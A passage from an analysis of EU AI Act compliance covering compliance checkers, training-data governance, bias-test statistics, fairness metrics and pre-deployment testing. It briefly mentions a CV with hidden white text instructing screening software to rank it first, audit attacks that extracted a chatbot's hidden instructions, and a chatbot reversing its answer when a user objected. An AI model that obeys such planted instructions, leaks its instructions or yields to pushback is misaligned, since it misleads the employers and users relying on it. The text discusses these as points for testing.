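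Many smaller companies turn to free online tools for an answer. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) selected 12 of 45 such tools, partly by popularity, including one that belongs to the Commission. They wrote six scenarios, including a provider of CV-screening software, an email spam filter and emotion recognition at work, which the Act prohibits. They ran all six through the eight tools that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports, and examined the other four separately.

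Ten of the 12 tools covered the classification rules in Article 6, but only three covered registration, so a provider claiming the exemption could easily miss the duty to register. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer. In an average report, about 65% of sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely".

Some classifications were wrong. TÜV Risk Navigator classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use for law enforcement in public places, with exceptions. A custom version of ChatGPT classified one system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked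 whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

The study does not give an error rate, because the researchers did not establish the legally correct answer for every output. They measured hedging by counting words from a list, but some hedging is appropriate when the law depends on facts the tool does not have. Their conclusion that the tools are useful only for early orientation seems fair. They also warn that users can omit facts or rephrase their answers until a tool gives them the result they want.

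### Self-classification or prior approval

That warning applies to the Act as well as to the tools. The provider describes the system, decides from that description whether it is high-risk, and avoids a great deal of work if it decides that it is not. The authority needs a reason to check, and since the Omnibus the public entry contains less information that might provide one. A dishonest provider could describe a ranking tool as a search function and expect nobody to check for years.

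Requiring an authority to approve every classification before a system goes on sale would probably have led to long queues or approvals without real scrutiny, since member states were late in setting up authorities even for the present rules. The authority would have had to review every spam filter and CV converter, or let providers decide which systems to submit, which would again be self-classification. Prior approval also would not have covered the manager's use of the chatbot, which begins after the sale.

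Self-classification is also harder to abuse because advertising counts as evidence of a system's purpose. A vendor that wants employers to buy a ranking tool has to tell them that it ranks people. Purpose is harder to establish when customers already know what a product can do, or when a company builds a tool for itself and never advertises it.

Under Parliament's 2023 negotiating position, a provider that thought its Annex III system posed no significant risk would have sent the authority its reasons, and the authority would have had three months to object. This compromise would have limited the extra work to doubtful cases, but with authorities in 27 countries still being set up, many deadlines might have passed without anyone reading the file. The final Act replaced this procedure with registration. Self-classification is more workable given how few inspectors there are likely to be, but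 it depends on outsiders being able to spot a bad claim. Deleting the summary of reasons from the public database was therefore a mistake, and restoring it would only require providers to write a paragraph.

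## Data governance: what must be shown about training and test data

From December 2027, a company whose CV-sorting software is high-risk will have to show that it developed the software on suitable data. Article 10 of the AI Act covers training data (which a model learns from), validation data (which developers use to adjust the model) and testing data (which they keep apart to measure how well the finished system works). For systems that involve no training, such as software that follows hand-written rules, only the testing data has to meet the requirements.

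### From datasheets to Annex IV

The idea that a data set should come with a written description is older than the Act. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. An engineer can look up the temperatures at which a capacitor works, but developers often trained models on data whose origin nobody had recorded. The proposed datasheet was a list of questions for the people who made the data set about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it. Completing it was voluntary, and nobody checked the answers.

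The Act borrowed the term "datasheets" for Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. Where relevant, the documentation must include datasheets that describe the training data, including its origin and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. An inspector can see at once whether a datasheet is missing. Checking whether it is accurate takes longer, but market surveillance authorities can demand access to the data sets where their work requires it, so an inspector can compare the description with the data, which outsiders could not do with voluntary datasheets alone.

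Checklists for auditors still rely more on documents than on measurements. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with methods of verifying them, and sorts the methods into controls (procedures and documents) and tests (measurements). Eight of its nine methods for privacy and data governance are controls, such as confirming that the provider logs every transformation of the data and tracks versions of each data set. The only test is whether the data is encrypted, so an auditor who used only these nine methods could pass a data set with many wrong labels. The paper also includes a test for under-represented groups, but lists it under fairness, and its list of methods is not meant to be exhaustive.

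### Article 10 clause by clause

The table applies the clauses to the CV-sorting software. The Act names the subjects in the left column but mostly leaves the form of the evidence to the provider, so the records and tests are examples of evidence that would suffice.

| Clause | Record that would support it | What an inspector could test |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Design choices | Dated note on what the software predicts and which parts of a CV it uses | Whether the model receives only those parts |
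| 2(b) Collection and origin | List of sources, with dates, contracts and the original purpose of any personal data | Whether CVs picked at random trace back to a listed source |
| 2(c) Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Instructions to labellers; log of deleted and changed entries | Whether new labellers choose the same labels, and whether the logged steps turn the raw data into the final set |
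| 2(d) Assumptions about what the data measures | Statement of what each label stands for | Whether the label agrees with another measure of the same thing |
| 2(e) Availability, quantity and suitability | Estimate, made before training, of how many CVs the company needs from which groups and occupations | Whether the final counts match the estimate |
| 2(f) Examination for bias | Groups compared, method and results | Whether the method gives the same results again, and what it gives for groups the company left out |
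| 2(g) Measures against bias | What the company changed, with results before and after | Whether the improvement also appears on new data |
| 2(h) Gaps and shortcomings | List of known gaps, with a plan for each | Whether the data has gaps that the list omits |
| 3 Relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness | Comparison with the people the software will rank; rates of errors and missing entries | Whether official statistics and a hand-checked sample agree |
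| 4 Setting of use | Countries, languages and occupations in the data | Whether they match the instructions for use and the actual customers |

For points (a), (b) and (e), the company mostly needs to keep records as it works. Dates matter for (e) because a company that estimates its data needs after training will tend to conclude that the data it already had was sufficient. Origin is easy to trace if the company collected the CVs itself, and much harder if it bought them from a broker. The company must also record the original purpose of personal data. For a CV sent in 2019, for example, that purpose was to apply for a job. Recording this does not make it lawful to reuse the CV for training, because data protection law governs the reuse.

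A company that builds its software on another firm's language model may know very little about the model's training data. Article 25(4), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. The article doesn't specify how much of the training data the supplier must describe. A small software company probably can't insist on much, but it can at least test the finished system on its own data.

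An inspector can check labels fairly easily by having experts review a sample. If the labels record whether each applicant met the minimum requirements for a job, experienced recruiters could review 300 of the CVs. If they found 15 wrong labels, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. But the Act sets no maximum error rate. The Commission's 2021 draft required data sets to be free of errors and complete, which no large data set could achieve. The final text adds "to the best extent possible", so the dispute will be about how much more checking the company could reasonably have done.

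Point (d), on assumptions, is probably the most important item and the easiest to satisfy with an uninformative sentence. A company that trains its software on past hiring decisions assumes that recruiters hired the best applicants. If the recruiters favoured graduates of a few universities, the software will learn to do the same, even though every label accurately records the recruiters' decision. An inspector could compare the labels with how well the hired people later did their jobs, but could not do this for the people who were turned down, among whom mistakes are most likely.

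Point (f) singles out systems whose outputs influence later inputs. CV-sorting software can easily become one, because its rankings affect who gets hired and the company may train the next version on those hires. A useful record would mark which training examples come from decisions that an earlier version influenced. Without that mark, nobody can tell whether a pattern in the hiring data came from the recruiters' preferences or the software's rankings.

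Point (h) oddly requires the provider to identify gaps in the data "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", and how to address them. A provider that lists these gaps honestly would help an inspector build a case against it, so providers have a reason to keep the list short. An inspector might sensibly treat an empty list as a reason to look harder.

### Are 200 people enough?

Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It gives no numbers. Suppose the company tests whether its software correctly recognises applicants who meet a job's minimum requirements. The test set has 10,000 people, of whom 200 belong to an ethnic minority, and the software misclassifies 10% of the people in each group.

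A test on a sample only estimates the true error rate. The usual 95% margin around an error rate *p*, measured on *n* people, is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 200 people in the minority, it is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 4.2 percentage points. For the 9,800 in the majority, it is about 0.6 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 9.4% and 10.6% for the majority, and between about 5.8% and 14.2% for the minority.

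If the minority makes up 2% of applicants, a test set of 10,000 people that includes 200 of them is representative in the everyday sense, but it has too few minority applicants to detect bias reliably. If the software's true error rate were 10% for the majority and 13% for the minority, it would misjudge minority applicants nearly a third more often, yet a standard significance test on a set of this size would detect the difference only about three times in ten. The overall error rate would also barely reflect such a difference. If both groups started at 10% and the minority's rate doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise to just 10.2%. Bias is even harder to detect in smaller groups. If half of the 200 are women, the margin of error for minority women is 5.9 points.

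To cut the margin of error for the minority to one percentage point, the company would need about 3,460 minority applicants, roughly 17 times as many as it has. If they remained 2% of the test set, the full set would need about 173,000 people. It would cost much less to add minority applicants deliberately and give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate. The test set would no longer mirror the applicant pool, but it would better measure how the software treats minority applicants.

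Article 10(3) seems to allow this, because a provider can meet the requirements with a combination of data sets. But a provider could also use this provision to excuse a test set with few minority applicants by pointing to the many in its training data, although training data cannot show how well the software handles people who are not in that data.

So whether the set is sufficiently representative depends on what the company wants to prove with it. Testing 200 people can show that the minority's error rate is well below 20%, but not that the software treats the two groups equally well. It would be sensible for the company to write down, before testing, the smallest gap it wants to detect, perhaps as part of the assessment of quantity under point (e). An inspector could then check the arithmetic in a few minutes. The Act doesn't require this, and a company that prefers not to find a gap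 has little reason to do it voluntarily.

The formula also assumes that the company drew its applicants at random from the people it wants to learn about. If all 3,460 came from one city, the margin would be narrow but the figure could be wrong for everywhere else. Paragraph 4 deals with this by requiring the data to reflect the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires.

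### Sensitive data for finding bias

The company cannot count the minority applicants in its test set without knowing which applicants belong to a minority. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so bias against women or older applicants is easier to look for. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats this problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

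The original Act dealt with the clash in Article 10(5), which exceptionally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer can now check how its CV-sorting software treats disabled applicants. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could shut certain groups out of a public service. Article 4a does not oblige any of these added groups of providers and deployers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems can already use the permission to prepare for the bias checks due in December 2027.

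Everyone who relies on it has to meet six conditions, which the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* page sets out:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it to the state of the art, including by pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
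- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser. It widened the permission and replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the wider permission in principle, arguing that undetected bias can harm more people than the data processing puts at risk. But they wanted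 the "strictly necessary" test restored for all systems, and the permission for systems outside the high-risk category limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also objected that the word "may" left it unclear whether companies outside the high-risk category had to look for bias or could choose whether to do so.

The legislators accepted most of this. As Cooley notes, they reinstated strict necessity for both high-risk and other systems. They also added the sentence that rules out a new obligation, and the permit example answers a request for concrete cases. They only partly addressed seriousness. Companies outside the high-risk category may process the data only to address the kinds of bias that Article 10 covers, but the text sets no separate threshold for the severity of harm. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a company often can't know how serious a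 bias is until it measures it.

The safeguards also make bias testing harder to audit. Suppose an inspector arrives two years after the software's release and wants to recalculate the error rate for minority applicants. If the company corrected the bias and then deleted the ethnicity data, as it must, the inspector cannot reproduce the company's figures. An independent auditor might have watched the test before the deletion, but the ban on access by other parties, read literally, excludes the auditor too. A company that updates its software every few months could argue that it never finishes correcting bias and may therefore keep the data until the retention period ends. Someone will have to decide whether the company is still correcting bias or using the updates as a pretext to keep the data.

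The strict necessity requirement also conflicts with the need for a large sample. The company needs ethnic data on about 3,460 minority applicants for a margin of error of one point, but only about 865 for a margin of two. It is unclear whether the extra point of precision is "strictly necessary". The EDPB and EDPS say that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing, while market surveillance authorities enforce Article 10. A data protection authority could therefore tell the company that it holds too much sensitive data, while a market surveillance authority tells it that its test set is too small. The two authorities will need to agree on an acceptable sample size, preferably before the company has to choose one.

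Legal permission to use ethnicity data does not ensure that a company has it. Most applicants do not state their ethnicity on a CV, and Article 4a does not oblige them to answer if the company asks. Those who answer may differ from those who do not, so the data may still be unrepresentative.

### The draft standards on data sets and bias

European standards are supposed to supply the missing numbers and methods. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are writing one on data sets (provisionally numbered prEN 18284) and one on bias (prEN 18283). Once the Commission has officially cited such a standard, a provider that follows it will be able to prove compliance more easily. Both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The committee writing them had by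 then published its standard on quality management.

The data set standard has been in preparation since September 2024. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's page at the German standards body DIN, it will provide metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which correspond closely to the requirements of Article 10(3). Slides by James Davenport, who convenes the working group, include an outline from June 2025 (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The outline runs from planning through raw data, annotations and release to maintenance and retirement, and it includes a section on keeping testing data independent in meaning. That presumably means a reworded copy of a training CV should not appear in the test set. A metric for representativeness would settle part of the argument about the 200 people if it came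 with a threshold or at least a way of choosing one.

In the slides, Davenport openly raises the hardest question, which is how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary", and says that help would be welcome. Neither phrase is really technical. Whether synthetic data would have been enough is partly an engineering question, but how much intrusion a smaller margin of error justifies is a judgement about rights, which engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to make.

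The bias standard has a different weakness. Its scope, as quoted on StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* page, covers bias in data and bias from algorithm design. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". "Includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the scope refers to the AI Act, which protects people regardless of what the provider wants. But if the final requirements rest mainly on the provider's specification, a company could leave a group out of its specification and still comply.

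CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the standard can skip the formal vote, and the committee addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. If the standards on data and bias take this route, their first versions could be published with known objections unanswered. That is probably still better than having no standard when the duties start, as long as the second version follows.

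Until then, providers can use published documents that lack the same legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) is a technical report that maps existing rules and standards. Luxembourg's data sheet also lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias. A provider could adopt these now and document doing so, but an authority would still have to judge whether the result satisfies Article 10.

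### A documentation duty already in force

There is no record of compliance with Article 10 yet, but there is one for a simpler duty about data. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Using a template from the AI Office, providers must describe the main kinds of source, such as public data sets, licensed material, scraped websites and user data, and name the internet domains from which they took the most content. For models already on the market when the duty took effect, providers have until 2 August 2027, so a missing summary is not yet a breach.

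The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. That same month it approached more than 30 companies about their compliance with the Act's copyright rules, in some cases because their training-data summaries were missing. The approaches also concerned other copyright duties, so the number is not a compliance rate, but it suggests that some companies went a year without publishing a summary, even though they had a ready-made form for it. Filling in the form takes far less work than the ten items in the table for Article 10, and anyone with a web browser can check whether a summary has been published. If companies skip this public summary, it is hard to be confident about records that stay in a provider's files until an inspector asks for them.

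Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the gap. Publishers can use a list of scraped domains to identify companies to sue, but normally only authorities see a data governance file for CV-sorting software. Companies might therefore keep better records under Article 10 than they publish under Article 53.

A published summary is also difficult to verify. If a newspaper does not find its domain in the list, it cannot tell whether the provider left the site out of the training data or only out of the summary. Even an accurate summary would not help the company with the CV-sorting software very much, because it would show which websites the underlying model learned from but give almost no information about whether people like the company's applicants were fairly represented there.

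## Evaluation and testing before deployment

With good test data, a company can measure how well its CV-sorting software works, but it can't decide from the data alone whether the software works well enough to sell. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company to test the software against thresholds it has set in advance, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but neither article gives a number for these.

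People use "testing" loosely for several activities. Evaluation measures a property of a system, such as the share of qualified applicants it accepts. Testing, in the strict sense, compares that figure with a pass mark. Validation checks that the figure reflects real use. Software that accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in a set of CVs from 2022 may do much worse today, when many applicants write their CVs with a chatbot. (The "validation data" in Article 10 is something else.)

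### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 9 makes testing part of risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must take measures against the risks it has identified until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", though the article does not say who makes that judgment. Testing helps the provider choose the measures, and must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the other high-risk requirements. The provider can test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on sale, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

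"Prior defined" means the company must set the metric and the pass mark before it runs the test. Otherwise it could calculate ten metrics and report whichever looked best. An inspector can check the order by comparing the dates on the files, but this will not reveal an informal trial run that the company never recorded.

The Act does not define "probabilistic". It most naturally means that the threshold is a rate, with some allowance for chance. Suppose a company decides that its software may reject at most 25% of qualified applicants, and the software rejects 40 out of 200 in the test, or 20%. With the usual 95% margin, the true rate could be as high as 25.5%, so a cautious company would fail the software. With a one-sided 95% margin, which considers only how high the true rate might be, the upper limit is 24.7%, so the software would pass. Statisticians use both methods, so the company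 should choose one before the test.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). An employer can then compare the declared figure with its own experience. Robustness concerns errors and faults, against which the system must be "as resilient as possible", for example through backups. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the training data or designing an input to fool the model, as when an applicant hides white text in a CV telling the software to rank it first.

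The Omnibus added to the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under this rule, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. No similar rule exists for accuracy or robustness.

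### Who chooses the number

The provider initially determines what level of accuracy is appropriate because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* page, that level depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states. A company that describes its software as "a first rough sort" can defend a lower level of accuracy than one that promises to find the best candidate, even if customers use both products in the same way.

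A technical standard could narrow this choice. Article 15 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to set pass marks. The European standards being prepared may specify how to measure accuracy, but a single threshold for hiring, exam scoring and credit would make little sense.

Courts can also review the level a provider chooses. If a market surveillance authority considers it too low and orders a correction, the provider can challenge the order, and the national court can ask the EU's Court of Justice what "appropriate" means. The Article 15 duty begins in December 2027, so no such case can arise under it before then, and a ruling would probably take years after that. Judges would probably decide whether the provider had good reasons for its chosen level rather than set a number themselves.

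*Article 15*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates evidence an inspector can check with a yes or no from evidence that needs judgement. The first group includes documented error rates, robustness test reports and an alert for falling performance. The second includes whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. An inspector could check the first group quickly, but most disputes will be about the second.

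One reasonable way to justify a threshold is to compare the software with the process it replaces. If experienced recruiters overlook 25% of qualified applicants, software that overlooks 20% is an improvement on average. But recruiters at different companies make different mistakes, whereas the same software may reject the same person at every company that uses it. The threshold should therefore probably be stricter than the human error rate.

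### Equal error rates, unequal results

Choosing the metric can matter more than choosing the threshold. Suppose the company tests its software on two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the software accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
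| Unqualified applicants accepted | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Selection rate (all accepted ÷ all applicants) | 45% | 24% |
| Precision (qualified accepted ÷ all accepted) | 89% | 67% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions ÷ all applicants) | 85% | 88% |

The software has the same error rates for both groups. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of acceptance in either group, and an unqualified applicant has a 10% chance.

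By selection rates, it does not. The impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 24/45, or 0.53. The American four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the software fails clearly. The rule has no legal force in the EU, and in American law it was only ever a rule of thumb, since an employer could still defend its selection method as related to the job. (New York City's bias-audit law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no pass mark.)

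Precision is lower for group B, where one in three accepted applicants is unqualified, compared with one in nine in group A. Recruiters who notice this may trust the software's recommendations less for applicants from group B, which would harm the 160 qualified people it accepted from that group. But overall accuracy is slightly higher for group B, because the software rejects most people and most of group B is unqualified. A company that chose its metric after seeing the results could truthfully report that the software works better for group B.

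### Why the measures conflict

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), *t* the share of qualified applicants whom the software accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it accepts. The selection rate is then

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example, this difference is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the gap between 45% and 24%. When base rates differ, the gap disappears only if *t* equals *f*, but then the software is useless because it accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often.

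Precision is easiest to follow as odds, meaning the number of qualified people accepted for each unqualified one. These odds are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 8 in both groups. The base-rate odds are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B. Multiplying the two gives odds of 8 to 1 in group A and 2 to 1 in group B that a positive result is correct, which correspond to precision of 89% and 67%. Software that produces some false positives and some false negatives therefore cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups whose base rates differ. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved versions of this result in 2016.

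More accurate software would not remove the conflict. Software that accepted every qualified applicant and nobody else would have equal error rates and equal precision for both groups, but it would select 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.4, worse than the flawed version's 0.53.

The company could instead lower the acceptance threshold for group B. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing group A's threshold, it would have to accept 360 people from group B rather than 240. If 180 of them were qualified and 180 unqualified, precision in group B would fall to 50%. An unqualified applicant would then have a 22.5% chance of acceptance in group B, compared with 10% in group A. Using different thresholds is also legally risky, because EU equality law allows such positive action only within limits.

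### What a duty to avoid bias can require

No software can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ, so Article 10 cannot sensibly require it to. Article 10 also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. EU law sets no fixed ratio for this. A ratio of 0.53 would probably be enough to require the company to explain the disparity, and the equal error rates would be part of its explanation.

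This explanation holds only if the labels are accurate. Suppose the people who labelled the test data undervalued foreign degrees, and 200 of the 800 "unqualified" applicants in group B were in fact qualified. If the software accepts 10% of these 200, as it does of the other 600, it accepts 20. Group B then has 400 qualified applicants, of whom the software accepts 180, or 45%, against 80% in group A. The test would still show equal error rates. Of the fairness measures, only the selection rates, which do not depend on the labels, would hint at the problem.

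For hiring, an equal chance of selection for qualified applicants seems the best main measure if the company has good evidence that its labels are right. Without that evidence, selection rates should get more weight. The company should choose its main measure before the test, give its reasons, and report the other measures too. An inspector could then challenge the choice, which is impossible if the file contains only the measure on which the system passed.

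### A catalogue of checks

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues mapped the Act's high-risk requirements to methods of verifying them. They started from the seven principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines and added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these eleven headings into 48 narrower requirements and matched them with 66 verification activities taken from standards, audit manuals and research papers. They labelled each activity according to whether it checks the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

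Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and the other 53 are controls of procedures and documents. Testing is most prominent under Article 15, where it accounts for five of the seven activities. Assessors examine whether the company has put the system under extreme loads, monitored changes in the incoming data, injected faults, attacked the system, and checked its confidence scores. The other two activities are controls for backup components and for handing over to a human after a failure.

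The catalogue covers what to examine much better than what counts as a pass. Its one activity under "accuracy and uncertainty" concerns calibration. If software gives a set of applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of them should be. But software that gave everyone in group A a 50% chance and everyone in group B a 20% chance could be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish between members of the same group. Under fairness, an assessor verifies that the company has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the catalogue doesn't specify which metrics or what result, so the company in the hiring example could satisfy the check with any row of its table.

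Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They used it to organise varied evidence, including stress tests with heavy simulated traffic, simulated attacks, and a rule that a person must verify low-confidence detections. But the write-up mixes completed work with recommendations, and gives neither a detection rate nor a pass mark. It also interprets fairness oddly, as balanced data on attacks rather than the fair treatment of people. The case shows that assessors can use the catalogue to organise a file. Two teams would need to assess the same system separately to test whether they reached the same verdict. The researchers present the mapping as a shared reference to build on, and deliberately do not prescribe how to verify each point.

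### Automated checks for generative systems

Generative systems, which produce text or images, are harder to test than software that makes accept-or-reject decisions, because the same question can produce different answers and advice may have no single correct form. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and some related duties into 43 automated checks. Fifteen run before deployment, 14 determine whether a new version may go live, and 14 run while the system is in use. Each check returns a pass or a fail and saves a record linked to the relevant article.

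They wrongly give 2 August 2026 as the starting date of the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

To judge whether robustness is "appropriate", Paul and Nandy would require the provider to declare a numerical threshold and show where it came from. The threshold is the higher of a minimum based on the state of the art and the level claimed in the provider's documentation minus a tolerated drop. If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of test attacks, tolerates a drop of three percentage points and accepts a minimum of 90%, the threshold is 92%. An assessor can dispute each input. A provider can still lower its threshold by claiming less, but not below the minimum, so protection of the public depends on that minimum. They suggest taking the minimum from a published benchmark, or from a European standard once one exists.

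The bias checks repeat a request while changing one detail about the person, such as age or nationality, and compare eight features of the answers. These include how cautious the advice is, how much it hedges, how difficult it is to read and how often it contains figures. The software passes if no feature differs significantly between groups after a correction for running eight tests. This makes a vague idea measurable, but software is more likely to pass when the test is small, because small tests can easily miss a real difference, as with the 200 minority applicants in the CV data.

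Paul and Nandy tried the automated checks on two systems that specialists had also audited by hand. One was a high-risk chatbot that advised on creditworthiness and answered 12,000 questions a day, and the other wrote marketing text. The checks reproduced every problem from the manual audits, eight in the chatbot and four in the other system. In one set of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. The company had also rebuilt the chatbot's document library three times in six weeks without reassessing it, and the rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. A single test before launch would have missed this increase.

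The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the checks flagged, so automation saved most of the work of collecting evidence, but people still had to do much of the judging. Two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy do not report whether they wrote the checks before seeing the manual findings. They count three of the problems as serious enough for a penalty. Under the correct dates, the Act does not allow fines before December 2027 for two of these, the chatbot's missing human oversight and its lack of continuous risk management. The third, the unmarked marketing text, falls under a disclosure duty that already applies.

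The coded checks assume that someone has already decided whether the system is high-risk. They do not cover the quality management system, the conformity assessment procedure or registration, and they verify contracts with model suppliers only in part. The thresholds still rest on expert judgement. Paul and Nandy warn that passing the 43 checks certifies only the criteria in the code.

### Testing on real applicants

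All these methods can be carried out in a laboratory or on stored data, so their results may not hold in real use. Article 9 allows testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. To test an Annex III system on real people before putting it on the market, a provider must follow the rules in *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) or run the test within a regulatory sandbox.

The provider first sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The provider must also register the test. The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The provider must report serious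 incidents and is liable for any damage.

The participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can have their personal data deleted. Only the police can test a system without consent, and only if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the participants, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. In every test, it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.

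For CV-sorting software, these safeguards protect applicants but limit what the company can learn. Applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to everyone. Some may also agree because they fear that refusing would hurt their chances, even if the form says it won't. A rejection is also hard to reverse once someone else has the job. The safest design is for recruiters to decide as usual while the software ranks the same applicants in the background. This shows how often the two disagree, but not how applicants rejected by both would have performed. The time limit makes sense as protection for applicants, but even 12 months may be too short to find out whether the people hired are good at their jobs, which is the most important question about hiring software.

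The Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in many of the regulated products in Annex I. For others, including cars and aircraft, product-specific law will eventually contain matching requirements, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing under their own frameworks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, received an update on such frameworks for autonomous vehicles on 18 November 2026.

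### Regulatory sandboxes in late 2026

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan that both have agreed on. The sandbox can include real-world testing. It could help where metrics and thresholds are missing, because the provider and the authority can discuss them before the test rather than dispute them after the system is sold.

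The European Commission's *Article 58* page sets out the main terms of access to AI regulatory sandboxes. Authorities must answer applications within three months, small and medium-sized companies normally take part free of charge, and participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU. Under Article 57, participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to others.

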